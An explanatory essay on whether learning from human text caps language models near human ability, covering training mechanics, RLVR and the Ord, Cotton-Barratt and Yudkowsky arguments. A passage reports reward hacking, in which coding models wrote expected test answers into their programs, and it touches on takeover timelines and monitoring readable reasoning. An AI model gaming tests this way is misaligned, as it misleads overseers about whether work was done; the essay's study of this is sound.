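# Does learning from human text keep AI near human ability, and would that make it safe?

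## How language models are trained, and what a human ceiling would mean

A large language model is a computer program that reads and produces text. It gets much of its ability from learning to predict text that people wrote. Can a machine that learns by copying people become much better than they are? The answer matters for safety because the most serious worries about AI concern systems far more capable than anyone trying to control them. A limit near human competence, or "imitation ceiling", would make the sudden arrival of such systems less likely.

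People disagree about the ceiling partly because they disagree about what training does, and partly because they mean different things by "human". An arithmetic example will help explain what training does. The whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5 add up to 2,418. Someone who just adds the total for the multiples of 3 (1,683) to the total for the multiples of 5 (1,050) gets 2,733, because they have counted 15, 30, 45 and the other multiples of 15 twice.

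### Learning to predict text

Developers first cut text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model is given a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had about 50,000 possible tokens. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would have given the actual next token a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* explains that developers used to train one model for one task on data made for that task, but pretraining on general text is now the standard starting point for systems that work with language.

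Training reduces a quantity called the loss. At each position the loss is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the model gave to the true next token, and the overall loss is the average over all positions. If a page gives the answer to the sum as 2,418, and that number is a single token, a model that gave it a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit there, and a model that gave it 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

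The argument for a ceiling starts from the fact that this measure depends only on how well a model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose seven in ten of the pages containing the sum give 2,418, the right answer, three in ten give 2,733, a common mistake, and nothing earlier on the page indicates which will appear. The model with the lowest possible loss then assigns a probability of 0.7 to the right answer and 0.3 to the mistake.

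Language models surpassed people at next-token prediction long ago, so "human level" should not refer to that skill. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people make a total of 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages of web text. The participants were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, then the best-known model, was right 56% of the time. A model with about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3 also beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, ended up near the average. In a second experiment, which estimated human perplexity from people's bets on pairs of tokens, people also did worse than small models.

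Some of that gap is an artefact of the test. It shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, perhaps because people are not used to guessing fragments. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models store more general knowledge than people do, and that a system can predict well and still plan badly. The last point matters most for the ceiling, because the dispute is about ability at things like the sum, which a model can get wrong even if it is far superhuman at its training task.

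The training task also doesn't describe what goes on inside the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution. Selection for survival and reproduction shaped the human brain, yet a person adding up multiples of 3 is not thinking about reproduction. The essay also cites a study by the developer Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line with helical curves in a six-dimensional space, a method that no one had designed. Knowing that a model was trained to predict the next token is therefore not enough to determine how good the machinery behind its predictions can get.

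### From a base model to a reasoning model

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given the sum, it may write a worked solution, or it may write another exercise, since worksheets list exercises one after another. Software generates text from the model by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. A setting called temperature (T) controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1, the two answers to the sum keep their probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. At T = 0.5 these become 0.84 and 0.16, and at T = 2 they become 0.60 and 0.40. As T approaches zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

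Developers then train the base model further, and from this point it no longer learns only from human writing. Even the first stage now mixes human writing with text generated by models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (the technical and safety report that accompanies a release) lists synthetic data from other models alongside text from the internet. In other work from 2026, Anthropic used model-written documents that resembled ordinary pretraining text to improve Claude's behavior.

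Reinforcement learning is a larger departure from imitating human text. The model tries things, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. In the older form for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that second model with a program that checks the answer, and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A correct answer scored 10 points and any other answer scored zero. Training then subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's probabilities drifted from their starting values. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, in mathematics and in following exact instructions. Scores rose on all three tests that the training targeted, but the average over all tests did not always rise.

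Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied the method directly to a base model, with no human demonstrations in between. Their procedure, carried over to the sum, goes like this:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at temperature 1, each with its reasoning followed by a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with 2,418. Say that four match. Those four get a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0. (A second reward, for laying out the answer in the required format, can be left aside.)
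3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The four correct attempts come out at about +1.73 and the twelve wrong ones at about −0.58.
4. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable.

The researchers did this with 32 questions at a time, for 10,400 steps. They kept a very small penalty for drifting from a reference model. Every 400 steps they replaced the reference with the latest version of the model, so the penalty applied only to drift from a recent version.

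Under the arithmetic in step 3, a question gives no signal about how to get it right if all 16 attempts fail, because every reward then equals the average. RLVR therefore needs the model to succeed at least occasionally, and much of the later argument depends on this requirement. RLVR may only make an ability the model already has appear more reliably, which researchers call elicitation, or many small steps of this kind may add up to a new ability.

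On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues had deliberately left human demonstrations out of its training because they believed that copying human reasoning limits a model to the level of its examples.

The checking program is called a verifier, and some verifiers let a model improve further than others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic algebra software, unit tests (which run a piece of code on sample cases), databases of facts, the results of games, and Lean, a proof assistant that can check every step of a mathematical proof. The verifier for the sum is an answer key, so somebody had to work out 2,418 beforehand. Lean doesn't need an answer in advance, so it can check a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. Most verifiers also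 miss some errors. Code can pass its unit tests and still fail on a case they left out, and an attempt that reaches 2,418 through two errors that cancel out is marked correct.

A model can also improve without further training if it uses more computation while answering, called inference-time compute. The simplest way to use this is to reason for longer. During training, the responses of Guo and colleagues' model grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. For the sum, a few hundred extra tokens are enough to try the numbers up to 20 first and find that 15 is in both lists. Another way is to sample many answers and take the most common one, which raised the model's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

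### Counting successes over many tries

If a verifier is at hand, one can simply keep sampling until something passes. The usual measure of how well that works is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

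since (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k tries fail. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems that their model Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per try. Put into the formula, those figures give:

| Chance per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
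| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |

The bottom row shows why the measure needs careful reading. With enough tries, a model will solve any problem it has a nonzero chance of solving on each try. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has a 1 in 1,000 chance per try and a pass@1000 of about 63%. A high score at large k may therefore reflect either real but unreliable ability or luck, and checking only the final answer cannot distinguish the two.

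Nobody knows p exactly, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives results that are too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated the chance that k samples picked at random from the 200 would include at least one that passed. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that this holds only if each sample is an independent draw from the model. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 0.2 when they allowed one try and 0.8 when they allowed 100. Higher temperatures make the samples more varied, and 100 near-copies of one answer are only slightly more likely to include a correct one than a single try.

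A pass@k score is also achievable in practice only if something can pick out the right answer. With a single try, the strongest version of Codex solved 37.7% of a set of 164 problems. With 100 tries and unit tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead chose the answer to which the model had given the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain had come from the tests.

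### What "human level" can mean

The phrase has at least four meanings, and they come apart.

A human ceiling can mean the ability of a typical person. This is the lowest standard, and it depends on who is counted. The paid volunteers in Shlegeris and colleagues' guessing game are a quite different population from the students who take the AIME.

A human ceiling can mean the ability of the best individual. AlphaGo, a Go program, met this standard in 2016 when it beat one of the world's top players. Anthropic uses a similar standard when assessing the risk of biological weapons, asking whether a model could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of this overall, but said the model might already be able to replace them in a few areas.

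Another possible ceiling is the human record, the best results that any person or group has produced and written down. No mathematician knows more than a fraction of published mathematics, so a model could know more of it than any living person without adding to it. Conversely, a model might prove something new and still make mistakes that a good graduate student would catch.

Last, a human ceiling can mean work of human quality, done at machine speed by many copies of a model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, suggests that many instances of Claude working autonomously might compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. This could happen even if each piece of the work were something a person could do.

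Whether Guo and colleagues' 77.9% on the AIME exceeds the human ceiling depends on which ceiling is meant. The score is far above the average human competitor's, which is the comparison they made, but below those of the best competitors, some of whom get every question right. It does not go beyond the human record, because the people who set the questions already knew the answers. It also doesn't measure speed or scale, though a program that can do this once can do it a million times. People with rival views of the ceiling often mean different ones. Someone who predicts that models will level off near human competence may mean the level of the best specialists or the human record, and a machine that beats most people is not evidence against either prediction.

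## The view that imitation keeps models near human competence

Before language models became dominant, many people who worried about AI expected machines to pass through the human range of ability very quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argued that human levels of ability are not special, so a system that was improving fast would shoot past them. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, replied in a February 2024 talk that the human range is special for language models, because the text they learn from is at that level. He argued that training on this text raises them quickly towards human ability, and that they may then level off. Ord allowed that a model could still know more subjects than any one person and write faster, but the ceiling he proposed was the level of the best people in each area.

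In its strongest form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model gets its abilities by emulating what people have written.
2. Gains from emulation shrink as the copy gets close to the original, since fewer differences remain to learn from.
3. Training after the pretraining stage mostly draws out abilities that the model already has, and adds few new ones.
4. So language models will slow down somewhere near the best human performance, and won't pass swiftly to a level far beyond it.

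Some people who accept this view also argue that it makes AI safer. If progress slows near the human level, they expect AI to change the world over years instead of weeks, which would leave time to notice and correct problems. They also expect people to be able to follow the plans that AI systems make, because a person could have made similar ones. None of this follows from the premises alone. Many fast copies of a human-level system might still be too much for people to follow, and extra time helps only if people use it to find and fix problems.

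### A chain of approximations

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written widely on risks from AI, worked out the argument in detail in December 2023. He first distinguished language models from most machine learning, which is meant to recreate the human ability to learn. A language model, he argued, reproduces what people have said after using that ability, so it emulates humanity's collective knowledge. He then described actual models as the weakest in a series of approximations.

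The true distribution of human writing is at the far end of the chain. Cotton-Barratt includes text that people would have written in worlds slightly different from ours, including some a little in the future. A perfect predictor of this distribution would be extremely powerful. To predict how a long document continues, it would have to infer who was writing and how that person thinks, so it would need models of people as rich as the people themselves. It could probably also tell which untested scientific theories were likely to come next. It would do worse with radically new technology, because a document describing it is more likely to be fiction or a mistake than a report from a more advanced world.

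The next link is the best predictor that machine learning could produce in practice from all existing text, using a very large network and perhaps all the world's computers for a year. This ideal learner falls short of the perfect predictor because text is its only view of the world. If people have written about a subject rarely or badly, the text may not be enough to determine what is true. Actual models are weaker still because they have seen less text and predict even that text less well. Cotton-Barratt compared them to a drunk version of the ideal learner and said larger models were somewhat more sober.

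This chain ends well above human ability, which is a problem for anyone who thinks of the ceiling as a fixed limit. A reader objected at the time that the limit of predicting human text is superintelligence, and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* takes the same position. Cotton-Barratt answered that he meant models which only get bigger will fall below their earlier trend somewhere near the human level, because the mechanism behind their improvement stops working there. Other mechanisms would then have to take over, and he thought they would probably be slower. He had never meant that larger models would do nothing superhuman. His ceiling is therefore a predicted slowdown, which is easier to defend than a fixed limit but less reassuring, because the size of the slowdown depends on how fast the other mechanisms turn out to be.

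Cotton-Barratt accepted Yudkowsky's point for systems that don't copy anyone. A program that learns chess by trying to win can keep improving past the level of the world champion. But a model that explains physics well because it learned from physicists' explanations has few better examples to learn from once it matches the best of them. Cotton-Barratt made an exception for abilities that belong to the training process itself, such as how well a system learns a language or generalises from patterns. Those can go far past the human level, so language models' large lead over people at guessing the next token is not evidence against his view. He counted knowing the law and giving strategic advice among the abilities that imitation keeps near the human level. The division is probably not that clean, because a system much better than people at finding patterns might well find some in the law that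 no lawyer has noticed.

### Limited thinking, and two ways around it

Cotton-Barratt also gave a reason why models might fall short of people. A model produces each token by running its network once, called a forward pass. In one pass it can recall things and apply quick rules of thumb, but it has little room to work through a procedure. Similarly, most adults can recall that 3 × 7 is 21 but need several steps for a long division. Cotton-Barratt thought that even the ideal learner, given a single pass, would almost always fail to find the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one, although a patient person could do it on paper.

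A model can use many passes if it writes out its reasoning. Cotton-Barratt expected this to help when the model was prompted to show its thinking, but doubted that long answers would help by default. Reinforcement learning has since largely overcome this limitation, as in the DeepSeek model described earlier.

He allowed for two ways of exceeding human performance. One is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a particular task. He thought this could produce superhuman results where success is easy to measure, such as in choosing chess moves or writing persuasively for an audience whose reactions are on record, and he expected software to follow early. He did not expect fine-tuning to produce a superhuman company founder in the near future, because there would be too little data to learn from.

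The other is scaffolding, meaning software that surrounds a model, feeds it prompts and passes its outputs to other tools or copies of the model. A machine can easily be given more time to think. If a model's quick answers are about as good as a person's, its slow answers might be as good as those of a group of people working carefully. Without other help, that could be a higher ceiling. But developers could also train the next model on the slow answers, which would improve its quick answers, and then repeat the process. Cotton-Barratt guessed that each round would cost between $100 million and $100 billion and might be worth years or decades of human progress. He called this the "slow, boring path to superintelligence", though he thought it might eventually deliver centuries of progress in a year.

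A loop of this kind has worked in the game of Go. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Ord explained that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used extensive search to improve on its initial choice of move, then was trained to produce the improved move directly. By his account, it repeated this more than a thousand times and far surpassed human players before it stopped improving. He thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that the same procedure would work for language models, but a substantial chance that something similar would.

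Because of these exceptions, the argument depends heavily on the third premise. If later training only draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, fine-tuning and scaffolding can push it slightly past the people it copied. But if later training builds new abilities, the curve may bend only briefly or not at all.

### The limited supply of human text

In 2024 a writer who posts as JustisMills pointed to limited data as a different reason to expect a slowdown. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned by playing against itself, so it could create new games for as long as it had computing power. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and the supply of that text is limited. JustisMills suggested that if the leading developers were already using 5% of all the public text worth having, they could collect 20 times as much with enough effort, but not 1,000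 times as much, at least in the short run.

That shortage has since come closer. In January 2026, Asia Business Daily's *The Structural Limits of Artificial Intelligence* reported the research institute Epoch's warning that developers could run out of high-quality human text between 2026 and 2030. More computing power is a poor substitute. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's prediction error takes about a million times as much computation. At that rate, ten times as much computation cuts the error by only about 11%. This supports the premise that imitation has shrinking returns, but it doesn't show where ability will level off, because a small drop in prediction error can come with a large gain in what a model can do.

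JustisMills doubted that models could make up for a shortage of human text by writing more. Human text describes the real world, whereas a model's text repeats the model's own blind spots, and training on it would make them worse. Rogers (2026) raises a similar doubt in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, arguing that synthetic text can teach a model the form of a task, such as what a summary looks like, but cannot supply the facts that go into one. She adds that language models, unlike systems that learn games, need people to keep supplying information. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which systems that train on their own output degenerate as the supply of outside data falls.

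These arguments are strong against a model that trains on its own unchecked output, but much weaker when something outside the model checks that output. In the sum example, a model that often answers 2,733 can write all of its own practice attempts and still improve, because the program that rejects 2,733 provides information the model doesn't reliably have. Rogers's point holds for plain facts, since calculation can't reveal who won an election last week. It is weaker in mathematics, where the axioms and known theorems may already contain everything a new proof needs. The data limit therefore applies to pretraining, and to subjects where the only source of correction is more human writing.

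JustisMills concluded that language models were less likely than self-play agents to become "godlike overnight". JustisMills also liked that their basic skill is playing human roles, so their behaviour should be less alien than that of the Go programs, which won with strategies that people had long ruled out. Both claims compare language models with an older kind of AI, and JustisMills was still more worried about AI in 2024 than five years earlier.

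### How the forecasts have fared

The prediction that pretraining alone would hit diminishing returns has held up fairly well. Ord told 80,000 Hours that returns seemed to have started falling just after GPT-4. OpenAI's next large model, GPT-4.5, used about ten times as much computation, yet the company released it with little fanfare and soon announced plans to retire it. Ord noted that performance is hard to measure and that not everyone agrees with his reading. Even if he is right, the decline is weak evidence that human ability was the cause, because a shortage of good text, or the extra computation normally needed to keep reducing prediction error, would produce the same decline at any level of ability.

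The evidence so far goes against Cotton-Barratt's guess that the replacement mechanisms would be slower. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's research, compared three measures of AI capability and found that progress in 2025 matched the pace of the whole preceding era of language models. Growth on one measure may have slowed since OpenAI's first reasoning model, and the review's author was not fully convinced by the numbers, but they are hard to reconcile with a lasting slowdown near the human level. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, said in 2025 that pretraining probably was hitting a wall, as some people claimed, but that pessimism about AI progress as a whole was probably wrong.

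JustisMills's doubts about synthetic data have also held up poorly, at least as a forecast of what developers would do. Anthropic now lists text from other models among its training data. The claim about human roles has weakened too. In 2024 JustisMills conceded a reader's point that a system trained mainly on outcomes would no longer mainly play human roles, and developers have moved toward that kind of training. Ord said in 2025 that reinforcement learning had partly reversed the safety gains of the language-model era, because it brought back agents and reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its developers didn't intend. For instance, some coding models wrote the expected test answers into their programs instead of solving the problem.

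Cotton-Barratt was right about where superhuman performance would come first. In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that the recent leaps had come mainly in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Most work has no such check. Ord said that an AI learning to run a profitable café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. The forecast of no overnight jump has also held so far, but three years of fast progress have left much less breathing space than the safety conclusion implied.

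### Who holds the view now

Most people who still defend some version of the ceiling offer it only as a prediction about capability. This was already common in the early days of large models, when the rebuttal *Is GPT-N bounded by human capacities?* observed that people often used the claim to argue that a scaled-up GPT-3 could not reach general intelligence. Rogers does not use her account of the data to make a safety argument. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* rejects the idea that AI should pass quickly from the level of the least capable human to that of the most capable, and uses this to argue for longer timelines.

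Ruthenis, in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, adapts this view to account for AI's recent successes in mathematics, including its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a million-dollar problem about the flow of fluids. He thinks these results combine known pieces by known approaches, in constructions too laborious for any person to have completed. He sees no equivalent of "move 37", the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that became a famous example of machine originality. This limit is much higher than the one Ord described in 2024, since Ruthenis accepts that models can add to the human record and denies only that they have yet done so with new concepts. He also takes seriously the reply that more reinforcement learning would close the gap.

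David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, accept that systems that only imitate humans have a ceiling, but expect learning from experience to take AI past it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) saw no "fundamental blockers" that would keep AI at the human level under the current approach, as The Decoder reported. They treat more powerful systems as a serious possibility to prepare for.

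Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, argued in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) that language models would level off but that very dangerous AI would eventually come anyway. He wanted it to come later, because people were far from ready but were making slow, steady progress. He didn't think a plateau in language models justified confidence that dangerous AI was even 10 or 20 years away.

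Ord comes closest to making the safety argument today, though cautiously. In 2025 he called it a gift that AI had developed by imitating human writing, because this gave models a great deal of knowledge about human values and did not make them agents by default. Nobody had planned it for safety. By July 2026 his case rested more on gradual progress, which he thinks is somewhat safer because people can stay involved, monitor the systems and respond when things go wrong. He also values that current models reason in human language, which lets researchers read much of their thinking, and he thinks work that would make it unreadable could be among the most harmful research ever done. His median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world is 2038, but he can't rule out it arriving within nine months, and he supports a moratorium on superintelligence.

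## The view that prediction has no human limit

The argument for a ceiling assumes that a model gains nothing from being more capable than the people whose writing it learns from. Eight months before Cotton-Barratt set out his version, Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that this assumption is false, because predicting a piece of text is a different task from writing it and can be far harder.

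### Text that is easier to write than to predict

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. One line might read "8,633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which takes a minute on paper. A model reads from left to right, so it has to factor 8,633 before it can predict 89. If each number is a single token, a model that predicts only that a two-digit prime comes next, giving each of the 21 equal probability, has a loss of log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, at that point. A model that can factor 8,633, and has learned that the smaller prime always comes first, has a loss of zero. Training therefore rewards factoring, although nobody had to factor anything to make the list.

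A computer can multiply two primes hundreds of digits long almost instantly, but factoring the product is so hard that much of the internet's encryption relies on that difficulty. Yudkowsky made the same point with hash functions, which turn a text into a short string of characters that can't practically be reversed. A page that lists each hash before the original text is easy to produce but almost impossible to predict.

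Both examples depend on the order of the text, since a model that saw the primes first would only have to multiply them. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Tom Shlomi pointed out that real text often describes an outcome before the events that led to it. A predictor then has to work backwards from the outcome, which can be harder than the original process.

Predicting what a scientific paper says can take more understanding than writing it. Suppose a chemist describes a new reaction, runs it and reports a yield of 62%. The chemist can get that figure by weighing the product. Predicting it from the description of the method takes a good theory of the reaction, perhaps a better one than any chemist has. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post from mid-2026, gives a medical example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write up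 cases of a new disease that they don't understand. A weak model predicts that "fever" will follow "cough" because the two words often appear together. To keep getting better at predicting what happens to each patient, a model eventually needs something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors lack.

Predicting people's mistakes can also take more skill than making them. Someone who double-counted in an earlier exercise is more likely than another writer to double-count in the next one. A model that adjusts its probabilities for this has to recognise both the right method and the common mistake. Yudkowsky compared such a model to an actress who plays a character's errors convincingly but is not prone to them herself.

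### The structure behind the data

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus had already made a broader claim. As quoted in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025), Janus wrote that what a model can learn from the examples in a dataset is limited by "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", not by the most capable example. "Conditional structure" means the way some things make others more or less likely. Suppose one group of papers reports that a drug lowers a certain hormone, and another group, by people who have never heard of the drug, reports that the hormone makes a disease worse. No author has connected the two findings, but the papers together imply the connection, and a model that predicts both groups well might learn it. Janus allowed that getting such knowledge out of the model might not be easy.

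In the March 2023 podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever disagreed. He said that if the network is good enough, you can ask it what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, and it could extrapolate even if no such person exists. He said the extra insight would come from data about ordinary people. He argued that a model that predicts them well has to infer the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind what they write, and could then estimate what someone with different characteristics would do.

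Sutskever said this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree", so he was not claiming that prediction has no limit. In the same interview he said the approach of the time would go very far but was probably not quite the form that human-level general AI would take. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he later described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research to follow. That is compatible with his argument about prediction, but it suggests he no longer expected bigger models alone to be enough.

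### How far training gets

The prime-number example shows that the task has no human limit, but not how much of the task a model will learn. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, illustrated the difference in a reply to another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay. He described a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games after training has learned nothing beyond guessing, and you can infer little about its capability from the difficulty of perfect play.

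Factoring is probably a similar case. Suppose that one token in a billion is the first prime in a list like the one above. A model that learned to factor would reduce its average loss by about 4.4 billionths of a bit. Getting slightly better at ordinary sentences could reduce the loss much more, and a network of limited size can't learn everything. The medical example is stronger, because a theory of a disease helps to predict many pages and is often simpler than a long list of cases.

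The text may also not contain enough information to settle a question. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* points out that many explanations can fit the same data, so even a perfect reasoner may have to spread its probability over all of them. If every patient in the notes both farmed bats and drank from the same well, no amount of skill at prediction will reveal which made them ill. Scientists resolve such questions by running experiments that change one thing at a time, but a model in pretraining can only learn from reports of experiments that people chose to run. This is a serious objection to the strong reading of Janus's claim, though models could still find many connections that people have missed.

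Christiano agreed that a model trained to predict text would become much smarter than a human in the limit, but he thought the more useful question was how models get their abilities before then. A model can predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it can predict what a person would write while thinking the story through step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning, and it may not be able to reason much better than the people it copies. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways, but that copying human steps was more useful for most economically valuable work. He also expected AI to transform the world well before it came near the limit. If he is right, Yudkowsky's argument about where the training task eventually leads and Cotton-Barratt's argument about the models people will actually build could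 both be correct.

### What Kulveit disputed

Yudkowsky ended his essay with two stronger claims. He wrote that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human, and that it would therefore be surprising if they ended up thinking the way humans do. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied the next day, 9 April 2023. He agreed that learning to predict internet text does not imply a cap at human-level intelligence, but he objected to the comparison of difficulty and to the conclusion Yudkowsky drew from it.

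Human brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, a parallel that Astral Codex Ten draws too. That task has no upper limit either. For example, a friend of Kulveit's analysed the collision data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson, which requires a brain to predict the combined results of an enormous number of particle collisions. Kulveit argued that, with unlimited resources, predicting sensory input and predicting text are about equally general and equally hard. People and language models differ in the data they predict and in their architecture and resources.

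Kulveit thought some of Yudkowsky's examples were misleading for the same reason. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that could give a 20% probability to "mongo" being the next nonsense word a person made up. Kulveit replied that this would take far more than superintelligence, and that a mind with limited resources wouldn't waste effort on it. Systematic errors are easier to predict, but the simplest way to predict them is often to reproduce the process that causes them. A model might therefore think like a person in some respects and very differently in others, and the difficulty of its training task isn't enough to tell which respects those are.

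In the exchange that followed under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky said he had been answering people who think that training on human text can't make an AI smarter than the text. He agreed that the broader comparison Kulveit attacked was false, and said he had not meant to make it. Kulveit agreed that those people were wrong, but still thought that part of the essay's reasoning did not support its conclusion. His criticism weakens any inference from a superhuman task to a superhuman model, or to a model that thinks in an alien way.

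### What a model knows and what it writes

Even a model that has learned more than any person may still write like the average writers it was trained to predict. In the example of the sum, a model could be certain that 2,418 is right and, at temperature 1, still write 2,733 three times in ten, because its training rewards matching how often writers give each answer. Always choosing the most likely answer would remove the less common mistakes, which is one way that chess models have beaten the players they learned from, but the model would still give the answer that most writers give.

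Shlegeris and colleagues' guessing game shows that a model can be much better at predicting text than at writing it. Even GPT-2-large beat people at the game, though its own writing quickly became incoherent. *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* adds that a model's answers improve along with its predictions at first, but longer training could in principle make the answers worse. Children who have learned the rule for the past tense often say "goed" until they learn the exception. Likewise, a model that has learned how to add might at first get every sum right, and then learn from more data exactly how often people get them wrong. This is speculation, but it follows from the way the loss works, since the loss rewards a model for predicting people's mistakes as well as their correct answers.

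### Asking for text that nobody could have written

A user can ask a model for better writing by putting a heading or a description at the start of the text. The model then predicts what would follow, given that such a text exists. Researchers call this conditioning the model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines in detail what happens when the requested text is beyond any human author's ability.

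The researchers gave a version of GPT-3.5 a document to continue, titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The model wrote that, unfortunately, there is no single solution. This was a reasonable prediction, because a document with that title probably would not contain one. When the researchers labelled the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. They could not tell whether it was now making its best attempt or only predicting a document whose writer claimed to have the answer. These were single samples from a model that had already had further training, so they illustrate the problem but do not show how common it is.

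A model that predicts text perfectly will rarely write the kinds of pages that are rare in that text. Suppose a million pages claim to solve a famous open problem, of which 900,000 are by cranks, 99,990 are fiction or jokes, and 10 are genuine. A model that predicts these pages perfectly will write a genuine solution only once in 100,000 tries, even if it is able to produce one. Now suppose the prompt adds that three named experts have checked the proof. If such a statement appears on half of the genuine pages, one in a hundred of the fictional ones and one in a thousand of the cranks' pages, that leaves about 5 genuine pages, 1,000 fictional ones and 900 by cranks. The chance of a genuine solution rises to about 1 in 380, which is a great improvement, but the model will still usually write something else.

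Hubinger and colleagues thought that enough detail would solve this part of the problem. Developers could label all the training text with its true date and web address, then ask for a page from a reliable site. The prompt could also include signed endorsements, or show that the page was still up on days other than April Fools' Day. Giving a future date is less promising. GPT-3.5 tended to write as if it were the present even when told otherwise, and an earlier version often judged news articles to be fake if they carried dates after 2022. The pattern was erratic, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100. The researchers suspected that models treat text about the future as fiction, but said this needed more study. If a model only predicts text that could plausibly exist today, prompts set in the present can't bring out a superhuman ability that no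 one alive today could plausibly show.

Sutskever's proposal has the same problem. Most existing text about a person with far greater insight than anyone alive is fiction by writers of ordinary insight, so a model asked to continue such text may produce what those writers imagine a wiser person would say.

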